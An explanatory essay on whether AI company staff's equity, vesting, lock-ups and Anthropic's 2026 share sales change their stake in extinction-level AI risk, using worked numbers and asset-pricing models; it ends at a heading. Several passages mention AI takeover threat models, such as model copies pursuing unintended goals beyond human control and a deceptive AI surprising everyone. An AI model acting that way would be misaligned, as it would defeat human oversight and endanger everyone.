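# Why personal equity stakes matter little for extinction-level AI risk

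## How AI company staff hold shares, and what could make them worthless

Frontier AI companies, the few firms that build the most capable AI systems, pay their staff partly in equity, which means shares in the company or rights to receive or buy shares later. For founders and early employees, this equity can be worth far more than all the salary they have ever earned. They also help decide how long to test a system before release, how much to spend on security and when to hold a product back. Some of them think advanced AI could do more harm than any earlier product, up to and including human extinction. So it matters whether holding equity gives them a reason to take such risks lightly.

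Critics often worry that people who can sell their shares soon will care little about what happens to the company afterwards. To judge this worry, we need to know how staff get their shares, when they can sell them, and how different disasters would affect the shares' value. Whether someone owns shares, how much they own, and when they can sell vary separately at real companies, but people who argue about this tend to conflate them.

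### From grant to sale

Share-based pay begins with a grant, in which the company promises the employee a number of shares or share-like rights. A restricted stock unit turns into a share once the employee has met its conditions, usually by staying long enough. A stock option gives the employee the right to buy a share at a price set in advance, so it pays only if the share's value rises above that price.

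Vesting is the schedule on which promised shares become the employee's own. At American technology companies it often takes four years, and no shares vest until the end of the first. An engineer promised 40,000 shares on joining would own none after eleven months, 10,000 after a year and all 40,000 after four. If the engineer leaves after two years, the 20,000 unvested shares go back to the company. Companies use vesting mainly to keep people from leaving, but it also ties part of employees' wealth to the company's future, since they cannot sell shares they do not yet own.

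Even vested shares can be hard to sell. A private company's shares don't trade on an exchange, and the company usually restricts who may buy them. Staff normally sell through a tender offer, an organised sale in which they may sell some of their shares to investors or to the company. Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, began one in February 2026. Gülen (2026), in *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation*, reported that the sale was open to current and former employees, would probably total $5 billion to $6 billion, and valued the company at about $350 billion.

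Ben's Bites' *Anthropic completes an employee tender offer at a $350B valuation* relayed Bloomberg's account that employees sold less than the $6 billion of shares investors wanted, as they held on to stock ahead of the stock-market listing. The shares they kept rose in value. The listing price in November valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, though the price per share rose proportionally less than the valuation because Anthropic had issued many new shares in between. Employees' decision to hold is poor evidence of their views on safety, because people who expect a price to rise will hold whatever they think of the dangers.

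A listing, or initial public offering (IPO), lets the public buy a company's shares. The company can sell new shares, existing holders can sell some of their own, and each keeps the money from what it sells. The banks that run the sale, called underwriters, buy the shares at the offer price and sell them to clients. Most listings have a lock-up, a period after the listing when insiders may not sell. Without one, insiders could sell so many shares in the first week that the price falls. A lock-up may end on a single day or in steps.

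Tender offers and listings both let employees cash out, which means selling shares in the firm for money or for assets not tied to the firm. For example, an employee who sells shares and buys government bonds with the proceeds has cashed out. Vesting alone doesn't count, because the employee still has a stake in the firm.

### Anthropic's listing in November 2026

The public part of the process began on 26 October with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before a listing. On 10 November the company proposed to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Investors ordered about six times the shares available, and on 18 November Anthropic (2026) priced a larger offering of 980 million shares at $83.

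Trading opened on the Nasdaq the next day. The underwriters also exercised an option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the total to 1.127 billion. According to its closing notice, Anthropic sold 1,103,351,354 of these shares and received about $91.6 billion of the $93.5 billion raised, before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Existing holders sold the other 23,648,646, or about 2% of the offering.

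Those existing holders were the company's seven co-founders. Each sold 3,378,378 shares for about $280 million, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026), and seven times that share count equals the existing holders' total. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, valued each founder's remaining stake at roughly $20 billion. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, sold about 1.4% of his shares.

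The founders' sale still drew criticism. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, presented them as selling while the price fell. The order of events doesn't really support that. Anthropic and its banks set the sale price at $83 before public trading began. The first trade was at $111.50, and the shares did not close below $83 until 24 November, a few days after the sale, when they closed at $81.91.

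Non-founder staff together hold more than the founders do. In *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, Compton (2026) cited reports that about 5,300 employees hold a combined $232 billion. The mean is nearly $44 million each, but the typical employee almost certainly has much less because early joiners tend to hold far more than recent ones.

The lock-up terms allow a rough check on the total. Staff and other non-founder insiders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first trading day. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), based on the 10 November amendment, gave a nearly identical figure and reported that the cap was 10% of the group's locked-up holdings. The group would then hold about 3.15 billion shares and share-like rights, worth about $261 billion at the offer price. The group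 also includes former employees, consultants and outside directors, so the two estimates are roughly consistent.

Anthropic's final prospectus, the sale document it issued once the share price was set, states when each group may sell. The dates below come from readings of the prospectus by Novaknown and by MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), and from Tangermann's account of the founders' terms.

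| When | Who may sell | How much |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026, the first trading day | Current and former staff, consultants, and directors and officers who are not founders | 10% of their locked-up holdings, at most 315 million shares |
| 15 December 2026; 5 January, 19 January and 2 February 2027 | Larger holders | Up to 303, 303, 353 and 353 million shares |
| After the results for 2026 | Staff, among others | A further 35% for staff; about 1.7 billion shares across all holders |
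| After the first-quarter results, about 180 days after the listing | Founders | Up to 29% of their holdings |
| In steps after later results | Everyone still under lock-up | The remainder |

An employee with 100,000 fully vested shares, for example, had $11.15 million on paper at the first public trade but could sell only 10,000 of the shares. By the close on 24 November, the other 90,000 had lost about $2.7 million in value. The employee can sell another 35,000 after Anthropic publishes its annual results, and the last 55,000 later.

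Outsiders can't tell how many staff sold shares in the first window, because ordinary employees don't report their trades. Officers and directors must report theirs, and by 26 November none had reported a sale on the open market. Staff who wait to sell also risk a fall in the share price. According to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*, employees of the chip company Cerebras who kept their shares saw the price drop sharply within six months of the listing.

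Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust generally has the power to elect a majority of the company's board. Its trustees, whom the company's registration statement describes as "financially disinterested", are meant to influence the company without having a stake in its share price. The founders, by contrast, each own about $20 billion of equity. All seven have pledged to give 80% of their equity to philanthropic causes, though the pledge is not legally binding. If they honour it, each will keep about $4 billion at the same share price, but the dates on which they may sell will not change.

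A special share gives the founders jointly 50.1% of the general shareholder vote but no claim on the company's profits. Under the terms in the registration statement, a founder could sell ordinary shares, and so care less about the share price, without losing any of that voting power.

OpenAI is at an earlier stage. *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that on 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced it had submitted a confidential S-1 but left the timing open, saying "it may be a while". In late November, Tangermann still described it as looking to follow Anthropic onto the stock market.

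### The ordinary worry about selling early

A person's financial horizon is how long their wealth stays tied to the firm's future value. Short-termism means accepting larger losses after that horizon in exchange for gains before it. Suppose a share stands at $80 and a team learns that its new product may hide a serious flaw. Repairing it would cause a long delay and leave the price at $80. Releasing the product at once would raise the price to $100 for a year, after which there is an even chance that the flaw comes to light and the price drops to $20. Someone who has to hold for two years can expect an average of $60 a share from release and $80 from repair, and so has reason to prefer repair. Someone free to sell within the year can get $100 from release and leave the buyer to bear any later loss. This works only while buyers don't know what the seller knows, which is why the worry centres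 on hidden risks. A lock-up or a slow vesting schedule lengthens the horizon and makes such a sale harder, while a tender offer shortens the horizon.

### How bad a disaster can be

In that example, the damage was a fall in the share price. People who worry about AI also fear much worse, and the word "disaster" covers all of it. To work out who loses what, it is more useful to sort disasters by what they leave behind than by what caused them. Suppose a company releases a model with a defect that its tests missed. This could turn out in three ways.

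A **firm-level disaster**, such as a lawsuit, a scandal or a collapse, destroys much of a company's value while the wider economy goes on. Suppose the company's model leaks confidential records from the hospitals and banks that use it. Customers cancel, regulators order the product off the market, many claims for damages follow, and the shares lose 90% of their value. The company's staff and the people whose records leaked are badly hurt, but most other people's savings barely change, and a rival's shares may well rise.

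A **survivable catastrophe** gravely harms many people but leaves most people alive and most assets worth something. In this version, the defect lets a small group extract working instructions for a new virus, and twenty million people die. Markets crash and governments close their borders, but most houses still have owners, most bank accounts still pay out, and shops still take money for food. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and the world's main stock exchanges kept trading throughout.

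An **extinction-level catastrophe** kills everyone, or ruins everyone so thoroughly that no asset keeps its value. In this scenario, companies and armies have come to depend on copies of the model, the copies pursue goals that nobody intended, and people permanently lose control of them. Any survivors would have no court to enforce a claim and no buyer for anything they own. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that even Anthropic's registration statement mentions this possibility, though only briefly.

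The definitions do not cover a disaster that killed, say, nine people in ten, which would be neither survivable in this sense nor quite the end of everything. What the survivors could buy, and what they could use to pay for it, would depend on the details.

Shareholders and people who never owned a share both stand to lose something in each of these cases. At which points on this scale does the date of sale change what a shareholder loses?

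## The argument that extinction makes no difference between holding and selling

In an extinction or a near-extinction collapse, the date of sale makes no difference. Someone who sold in November and someone who never sold would both be dead, or would both own things they couldn't exchange for food. The usual worry about early selling is that the seller can leave a loss with the buyer, as in the example of the product with a hidden flaw. If that flaw had killed everyone, the seller would have lost the money just as the buyer lost the shares. Selling can transfer the risk of a lawsuit to the buyer, but the seller still bears the risk of extinction.

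Some people who worry about AI have made this argument. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains Carlsmith's move from a grant-making organisation to the company, and readers argued in the comments about whether people in such jobs should accept shares. One commenter, who wanted Anthropic staff to give their money away soon, wrote that there is "no point being a rich philanthropist" if the world ends before the money has any effect.

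Investors have made a similar argument about nuclear war. In 2022 Peter Berezin, chief global strategist at the firm BCA Research, put the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear conflict within a year at 10% but still advised clients to stay bullish on stocks. The economist Buiter (2022) summarised the reasoning by saying that such a war could take share prices to zero, but the price of every other asset would fall too, if markets still existed. Daily Maverick quoted Berezin as saying that with a missile on its way, "the size and composition of your portfolio becomes irrelevant".

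Investors in AI companies seem to think along similar lines. Anthropic's share filing warns them of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). But an investor who bought government bonds instead would be no better off if the warning came true. In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Axios, 2026), Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, was far less worried about AI ending humanity than about operational or security failures. He compared a possible AI stumble to that of CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a large part of its market value after releasing a faulty software update. This is weak evidence that investors have thought the argument through. Some may not believe in the danger, and Axios found others who thought talk of doom helped sales.

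### The comparison in numbers

The hold-or-sell comparison is what a person who keeps their shares ends up with in each outcome, minus what they would have had after selling. Suppose an employee can sell a block of shares today for $10 million. The chances and values below are invented and leave out tax and interest.

| Outcome | Chance | Value if held | Value if sold | Hold less sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
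| Things go well | 80% | $12m | $10m | +$2m |
| Firm-level disaster | 15% | $0 | $10m | −$10m |
| Extinction | 5% | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Weighting each difference by its probability gives 0.80 × $2m − 0.15 × $10m + 0.05 × $0 = $1.6m − $1.5m = $0.1m, so the employee does slightly better on average by holding. That result comes entirely from the first two rows.

Suppose the employee raises the chance of extinction to 20% and keeps the other two outcomes in the same proportion to each other. The chances of those outcomes drop to about 67.4% and 12.6%, and the advantage of holding shrinks to about $0.08m. It is about $0.05m at a 50% chance of extinction and about $0.01m at 90%, but it never turns negative. The advantage of selling shrinks in the same way for an employee who starts out with a reason to sell. If the shares would be worth only $11.8 million when things go well, selling is better by $60,000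 at the original chances and by about $51,000 when the chance of extinction is 20%.

The general rule takes one line. Let *q* be the chance of an outcome in which every asset pays nothing, and let *D* be the average of hold less sell across all the other outcomes, weighted by how likely each would be if that catastrophe did not happen. Then:

hold less sell = (1 − *q*) × *D* + *q* × 0 = (1 − *q*) × *D*

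Unless extinction is certain, 1 − *q* is positive, so multiplying by it can shrink the difference between holding and selling but can't change which option is better. In the employee's case, *D* is about $105,000, and multiplying it by 0.95 or 0.80 gives the two answers above.

The zero in the bottom row is the difference between holding and selling, not the value of extinction itself. An employee may regard extinction as worse than any sum of money could express, but it is equally bad whether they hold or sell, so it cancels out of the comparison. Extinction would also kill the employee's children, which makes it different from the employee's own death, after which the children can inherit either $10 million in cash or shares that may have become worthless.

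The rule also holds for someone who dislikes risk. Suppose the employee minds each dollar lost one and a half times as much as they value each dollar gained. The firm-level disaster then counts as −$15 million, and selling is better by the equivalent of $0.65 million. At a 20% chance of extinction, selling is still better by about $0.55 million. Most people with nearly all their wealth in one company probably should sell some of their stake, and they have this reason to sell whether they think extinction is likely or nearly impossible.

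The phrase "in the same proportion" matters, though. Suppose the extra 15 points of extinction risk all come out of the good outcome, leaving a 65% chance that things go well, 15% for the firm-level disaster and 20% for extinction. Selling now is then better by $0.2 million. If the 15 points all come out of the firm-level disaster instead, holding is better by $1.6 million. Extinction contributes nothing to the difference in either case. The answer changes because the ratio of success to firm-level disaster changes, and holding is better only when that ratio is above five to one. This could well happen in practice, since news that makes extinction look more likely may also change an employee's view of how the company will do if everyone lives. An employee deciding whether to sell should therefore base the decision on how the company is likely to do if people survive.

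### The same result in asset prices

Economists who model share prices have reached similar results. They start from the observation that people will pay more for an asset that pays out when they are otherwise poor. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) applies this to AI companies. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, supplied an outline and a set of tests, and AI agents wrote and revised the model, proofs and text. Chen then fixed a handful of errors by hand and added a preface about what had gone wrong.

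In the model, ordinary households buy listed shares, and their willingness to pay sets the prices. Another group owns private AI businesses that households can't buy into. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI productivity. With the paper's numbers, a singularity that people survive raises total consumption by 50% but halves the fraction that goes to households, so they consume 25% less than before. Listed AI companies' portion of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%. AI shares therefore do best when households have become poorer, and households will pay extra for that protection. But some singularities cause extinction, after which no shares pay anything.

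Proposition 2 of the paper is that the gap in valuation between AI shares and other shares narrows as a larger fraction of singularities cause extinction. With a 1% yearly chance of a singularity and no extinction risk, AI shares trade at 26.5 times their annual dividend and other shares at 13.3 times. If a fifth of singularities cause extinction, the figures fall to 20.5 and 12.0. Setting the fraction to 100% in the formula gives about 8.6 for both kinds of share. AI shares never trade at a lower multiple than other shares.

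The reason is close to the one in the employee's case. Extinction adds nothing to either price, so making it more likely only reduces the probability of outcomes where the two kinds of share differ. The employee's preference could flip when extinction replaced success because the firm-level disaster was still possible and favored the opposite choice. Chen's model has no outcome in which AI shares do worse than the rest, so the gap can't reverse. Chen noted in the preface that the agents should have treated consumption after extinction as undefined rather than zero, and that a different proposition is wrong as written. Neither flaw affects Proposition 2, which requires only that extinction pays nobody.

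Chen compared one kind of share with another, whereas an employee who sells gets cash. Barro (2005), in *Rare Events and the Equity Premium*, comes closer to that choice by comparing shares with short-term government debt, known as bills. Over the long run, shares in rich countries have returned about seven percentage points a year more than bills, and Barro wanted to explain why investors demand so much extra. Barro's proposed explanation was rare disasters, and the model includes two types. In one, output falls sharply but people keep their property and the world goes on, as in the Great Depression. The other is the end of the world, such as through all-out nuclear war or an asteroid collision.

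The extra yearly return on shares comes out as approximately:

*θσ*² + *p*(e^(*θb*) − 1)(1 − e^(−*b*))

Here *θ* measures how much investors dislike risk, *σ* is the ordinary year-to-year variation in growth, *p* is the yearly chance of a survivable disaster, and *b* is the size of the fall in output on a logarithmic scale. With a 1% yearly chance that output halves, and Barro's other baseline values, shares have to return about 3.4 percentage points more than bills. The chance that the world ends does not appear in the formula, because a higher chance raises the return that investors require on shares and on bills by the same amount. Investors require a higher return on shares for the risk of a depression, because bills would have protected them from it, but not for the risk that the world ends, when bills would be no help.

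### Ruin without extinction

Barro also treated a general default, in which people lose their rights to all assets at once, as equivalent to the end of the world in its effect on prices. The argument also covers people who survive but lose everything they own, but only if cash and anything the seller could have bought with it lose the same proportion of their value as the shares do.

This condition is strict, because the decision can change if cash keeps even 5% of its value while shares keep none. If the employee's extinction row is replaced with a worldwide ruin in which shares and cash both keep 5% of their value, the employee has $500,000 either way and the difference is still zero. If cash keeps 5% and the shares keep nothing, the bottom row becomes −$0.5 million. At a 5% chance of ruin, this reduces the advantage of holding from $0.1 million to $0.075 million. At a 20% chance, selling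 is better by about $16,000. Counting in dollars probably understates the effect, because $500,000 would mean far more to someone whose neighbours had nothing. The condition can also fail in favour of holding, since a person who held shares comes out ahead if hyperinflation destroys the currency while companies keep their factories.

Past disasters show how often cash and shares have lost value together. *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Barro 2006), the published version of this work, drops the end of the world from the model but reports asset returns from countries whose economies had shrunk sharply. The averages below are annual and adjusted for inflation.

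| Crisis | Shares | Government bills |
|---|---|---|
| First World War | −16.0% | −9.0% |
| Great Depression | −15.3% | +7.5% |
| Second World War | −13.5% | −18.0% |
| Later depressions in Latin America and Asia | −27.8% | +6.7% |

Each figure uses data from only three to nine countries, and the countries with data on shares aren't always the ones with data on bills. Still, the difference between peace and war is large. In peacetime depressions, someone who had sold shares and bought bills was much better off. In the world wars, shares and bills both lost heavily, mostly because inflation reduced the real value of government debt. In Italy between 1943 and 1945, bills lost about 53% of their real value a year and shares about 34%.

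The condition seems to have roughly held in the wars, but only for a seller who bought bills. Barro suggested that gold, diamonds and perhaps Swiss bank accounts would have done better, and someone who sold shares in 1938 could have bought any of them. The figures also cover whole stock markets, and shares in a single AI company would probably fall further, especially if people blamed it for the catastrophe. A catastrophe would therefore have to be a good deal worse than either world war for the date of sale to make no difference.

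Cash may also hold its value longer than shares as a catastrophe approaches. *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, discusses people who expect AI to kill everyone. When asked whether they are betting on a fall in the stock market, many answer that there is no way to bet on the apocalypse. The post replies that they could profit from the signs of deterioration beforehand. Many of these people had insisted to its author that there would be no signs, because a deceptive AI would take everybody by surprise.

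If extinction comes without warning, share prices will hold up until the end and early sellers will gain nothing. If there are warnings, prices may drop while banks and shops are still open, and early sellers will be richer for a while. How much that is worth depends on what the money can buy in the time left. Shares could also fall during a scare that everyone survives. Daily Maverick's article raised a similar problem with Berezin's advice, which is that if the market has badly underestimated the risk of nuclear war and later corrects itself, shareholders will lose money without any war. Selling earlier avoids that loss, but the loss belongs with the survivable outcomes, not with extinction.

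### Choosing when to sell and choosing what to risk

The date of sale gives no protection from extinction, which undercuts the common suspicion that people who have cashed out have less to fear from it. When the employee's chance of extinction rises from 5% to 20%, the expected value of the shares falls from $9.6 million to about $8.08 million. Had the employee sold, the expected value of the cash would have fallen from $9.5 million to $8 million. The holder's loss is only about $16,000, or roughly 1%, larger than the seller's, and both also stand to lose their lives. In extinction, the cash that Anthropic's founders took out of the November listing and the shares they kept would both be worthless. A ten-year lock-up would give the founders more reason to fear a scandal in year nine without giving them more to lose from extinction.

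Owning shares may still affect choices about extinction risk. The hold-or-sell comparison treats the chance of each outcome as fixed, which is reasonable because an employee's sale of some shares doesn't change the chance of extinction. Decisions about testing, security and release can change it, along with what the shares will be worth if everyone survives. Carlsmith put the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits, but planned to accept Anthropic shares anyway, at least at first. Carlsmith also acknowledged a conflict of interest, because staff with shares and influence lose money when they choose safety over commercial success, and could lose a lot if the company dropped out of the AI race.

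Some people go further and say that nobody who took extinction seriously could be swayed by money. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) gives two reasons to doubt this. The personal downside of taking such a risk can be small compared with the benefits, even for someone who cares unusually deeply about humanity's future. And a person who expects others to build the system anyway may think that holding back would achieve little. A reader who replied to Carlsmith added that nobody can measure these risks well, so it will rarely be obvious that a particular decision puts humanity's survival at stake. This uncertainty makes it easy for honourable people to talk themselves into the profitable answer. Whether shares reward gambling with everyone's lives depends mostly on the size of someone's stake in the company's success, and an employee who must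 wait ten years to sell may be as tempted as one who can sell tomorrow.

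## The objection that money can be enjoyed before the end, or protect some people

The zero in the extinction row of the hold-or-sell comparison is the value of what two people own on the last day, so it leaves out anything they bought earlier. An employee who sells shares and enjoys five years of travel has gained something that a colleague with locked shares has not, even if extinction follows. The zero also depends on no people or property surviving. If some people survive with some of their property, it may matter a great deal who had money beforehand, and in what form.

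### Money now and money later

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, worked out what the expectation of extinction does to saving. People generally try to keep their spending fairly even over their lives, which economists call consumption smoothing, so they save for years when they expect to need money. Someone who expects to be dead has no such years to save for. If many people expect extinction, they save less and borrow more, and interest rates rise. Fast growth has the same effect, because people who expect to be rich soon see little point in saving. The simplest version of the rule is:

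*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*

Here *r* is the interest rate after inflation, *ρ* is impatience (which includes the chance of dying), *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *σ* measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. Extinction risk raises *ρ*.

This is compatible with the earlier result about holding and selling. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) showed in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that the price ratio of two assets that pay on the same date depends only on outcomes in which money still has value. So the risk cancels out between shares and bonds that both pay in 2036, but not between money in 2026 and money in 2036.

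Suppose an employee's shares are locked for ten years and the risk of extinction is 5% a year. The employee's chance of being alive to enjoy them is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To make up for that risk, the shares would have to grow by an extra 1/0.95 − 1, or about 5.3%, each year. Shares worth $10 million today would have to be worth $16.7 million in ten years, on top of any growth the employee would want for other reasons.

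| Yearly risk of extinction | Chance of being alive in ten years | Extra return needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 90% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 60% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 11% | 25% |

The table assumes that an extra dollar would please the employee equally in any year, and that the risk stays constant. If the risk were 10% a year for three years and then vanished, the chance of reaching year ten would be 73%, and waiting beyond the third year would add no risk.

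A constant 5% a year is a very pessimistic assumption, since it would leave humanity only about a 2% chance of reaching 2100. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reported that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, or about 0.07% a year on average. AI company leaders have mentioned figures of 10% to 25%. A 25% risk concentrated entirely in the next ten years would average about 2.8% a year.

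Actual lock-ups are also much shorter than ten years. Anthropic's founders can sell some of their remaining shares about 180 days after the listing. At a 5% yearly risk, the chance of dying in that time is about 2.5%, but over a four-year vesting schedule it rises to about 19%.

Savers don't seem to be earning extra interest for the risk of extinction. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the 30-year interest rate after inflation at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on long-term American government bonds fell around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities. Yields may have fallen because investors came to expect slower growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely.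 They may also have fallen because AI gains went to wealthy people who save a lot, or because the government's finances looked safer. The data don't show which explanation is right, but they give little sign that investors are pricing in a growing risk of extinction. An employee who believes in a 5% yearly risk therefore gets no extra interest for bearing it, and has more reason to want the money early.

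### Do people spend as if time were short?

Some readers doubted that anyone behaves this way. One reply uses an idea from card games called "playing to your outs", in which a player who can win only by drawing an ace should play as though the next card will be an ace. Likewise, if extinction makes every plan equally worthless, people should plan for the world in which they survive. Suppose an employee can sell shares for $1 million today or wait a week and have $1.5 million, with a 50% chance that everyone dies before then. Unless the employee can get a lot of enjoyment out of $1 million in a week, the main effect of selling is to leave them $500,000 poorer if everyone survives, even though waiting is worth only $750,000 on average.

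More time before the end strengthens the case for selling, though perhaps less than one would think. Suppose an employee has $10 million to last fifty years, earns no interest, and gets the same added satisfaction from each doubling of yearly spending. The best plan is to spend $200,000 a year. If there is a 50% chance that everyone dies after five years, the best plan is instead to spend about $364,000 a year for five years and $182,000 a year after that. Switching to this plan is worth about as much as spending 3% more every year under the old one. Even at these odds, a rule that held the employee to $200,000 a year would do little harm. An employee who had only a modest salary to spend, with everything else in locked shares, would lose more.

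The best evidence that people save less when they expect to die sooner comes from studies of individuals. Chow and colleagues cite work from Malawi, where people saved more and invested more in schooling after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. In the United States, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But college is a poor stand-in for saving, because a person who expects to die young may skip it and still put money aside for a family.

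Evidence about threats to everyone is thinner. In an earlier version of the argument, a forum post, Chow and colleagues said that people who saw a greater risk of nuclear war during the Cold War saved less, but the 2023 draft says that Americans who saw a greater risk saved more. These surveys are a poor guide to extinction in any case, because a nuclear war might leave survivors who need savings.

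A few people in AI safety have acted on the idea. According to *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement as doomsday thinking spreads*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has stopped saving for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to exist by then. *How much money should we be saving for retirement* suggests a milder rule, which is to save in proportion to the chance that transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) has not arrived by retirement age. But such people seem unusual. *You can't really bet on doom* describes economists who dismiss predictions of doom because the people making them won't change their behaviour to match.

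The value of waiting also depends on what money will be worth if everyone lives. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* that Musk expects AI to create so much abundance that retirement savings won't matter. Nicholas Decker argued instead, in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, that AI could greatly improve the things people buy, so that a dollar brings more satisfaction later and people save more. An employee who agrees with Decker has a reason to wait that may outweigh a modest risk of extinction.

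### From impatience to neglect

So far this explains why staff might want a tender offer sooner, but not why they would skip a safety test. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) tried to connect the two for humanity as a whole. In their model, each person faces a yearly chance *m* of dying alone and a yearly chance *M* of dying with everyone else. A selfish person multiplies the value of next year's spending by (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*), treating both kinds of death alike. For a family that values its descendants as much as itself, and whose births exactly replace its deaths, the factor is 1 − *M*, because children make up for an individual's death but not for extinction.

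If *m* is 2% and *M* is zero, the selfish person discounts next year by 2% and the family doesn't discount it at all. If *M* rises to 5%, the rates become about 7% and 5%. Growiec and Prettner concluded that a greater threat of extinction makes people more impatient, and so less willing to pay for measures that would prevent it.

That last step is weaker than the first. *M* is fixed in the model, so nobody in it can prevent extinction. The paper allows an exception where people believe that a measure will work, because they would then expect to live longer and become more patient. A developer deciding whether to run a safety test is often in that position.

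The paradox partly holds when most of the risk comes from elsewhere. If the risk is constant, humanity's expected remaining time is one divided by the yearly risk. Cutting the risk from 2% to 1% raises that time from 50 years to 100, but cutting it from 5% to 4% raises it only from 20 years to 25. A safety team that expects other companies to cause a disaster anyway has less to gain from its own care, whether its staff can sell their shares tomorrow or must wait ten years.

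However, an employee who has already spent the money can have less to lose from extinction than one who hasn't. Suppose one employee sold early and spent the proceeds, and now has $200,000 a year to live on for the next forty years, while a colleague whose shares are about to unlock will have $400,000 a year. Assume again that each doubling of spending adds the same satisfaction, and that life on $2,000 a year would be barely worth living. The first employee is about 6.6 doublings above that level and the colleague about 7.6, so if everyone dies now, the colleague loses roughly 15% more. Most of what either would lose is the forty years of life. This estimate also leaves out their children and everyone else.

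A third employee who sold early and kept the money in an index fund has as much to lose as the colleague with locked shares. The employee who sold has less to lose only after spending some of the proceeds, and the very rich can't easily spend most of theirs. To use up the $280 million that each Anthropic founder received in November within ten years, a founder would have to spend $28 million a year. A long lock-up therefore gives the founders only slightly more to lose from extinction, by preserving some money that they might otherwise have spent. Early money can also pay for safety work. In their forum post, Chow and colleagues suggested that philanthropists who expect advanced AI sooner than the markets do could borrow cheaply now to fund it.

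### When a catastrophe spares some people

Estimates of "doom" often include outcomes in which people survive. Growiec and Prettner group extinction with permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but lose control of their future. Some people would presumably still own things in such a world, perhaps in very unequal amounts.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a milder transition, in which wealth matters more afterwards than before. AI replaces all human labour when it arrives, and the wages people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of the AI labour depends on its capital at that moment, relative to the average, raised to a power *λ*. If *λ* is zero, every household gets an equal share. If it is one, a household with twice as much capital as another gets twice as much AI labour, and if it is two,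 four times as much.

Households in the model therefore compete to build up capital before AI arrives. With *λ* at one, the one-year interest rate starts at 9.85% or 16.34%, depending on the forecast of AI's arrival, compared with about 3% when *λ* is zero. Households save around 80% of output, which Maresca calls extreme. They all start equally rich and save equally, so none becomes richer relative to the others.

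Bonds do not count as capital in this model, so they earn no share of AI labour and lenders demand high interest. An employee who sold AI shares would therefore lose their claim on AI labour by buying government bonds but keep it by buying shares in other companies. In Maresca's later paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate falls to near zero while the extra return on shares grows from 6% to over 20%. Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* explains that workers without access to risky investments save desperately in this version, which pushes the safe rate down. The two models differ on interest rates, but in both of them cash is a poor thing to hold through the transition. In Chen's model, too, AI shares protect households from losing out to AI. Wanting to be well placed afterwards is thus mostly a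 reason to keep shares of some kind. It also gives people more to lose from extinction, which Maresca left out.

Violent catastrophes are harder to judge. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* predicts that a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals would kill a large fraction of people but probably not everyone. John Clark Levin expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, which would leave few outcomes in between for wealth to affect. Even if Redwood Research is right and there are more such outcomes, the rich wouldn't necessarily be the ones to survive. AI systems that kept some humans alive for their own reasons might choose them without regard to money. A remote house with two years of food would help in a plague, but it probably wouldn't protect its owner from AI systems that had permanently taken control.

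Suppose a catastrophe that kills nine people in ten has a 5% chance of happening, and owning a shelter raises a person's chance of surviving it from 10% to 30%. If the company's safety work halves the risk of the catastrophe, someone without a shelter gains 2.25 percentage points of survival and the owner gains 1.75. The owner gains about a fifth less but still has a strong reason to want the safety work, especially since the world outside the shelter would be grim. The founders could already pay for a shelter out of November's sale, so the date when they can sell the rest of their shares makes little difference to their safety. The date matters more to an employee whose whole fortune is in shares they can't yet sell.

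## The objection that shares reward taking the gamble

People who keep their shares in an AI company and people who sell them would both die in an extinction, but reducing that risk may cost the shareholders more money. The shares do best if the company moves fast and everyone survives. Longer testing or a delayed release lowers profits in the outcomes where everyone survives. Shareholders therefore have a financial reason to accept a higher risk of extinction than they would if they owned no shares.

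### The price of a safety measure

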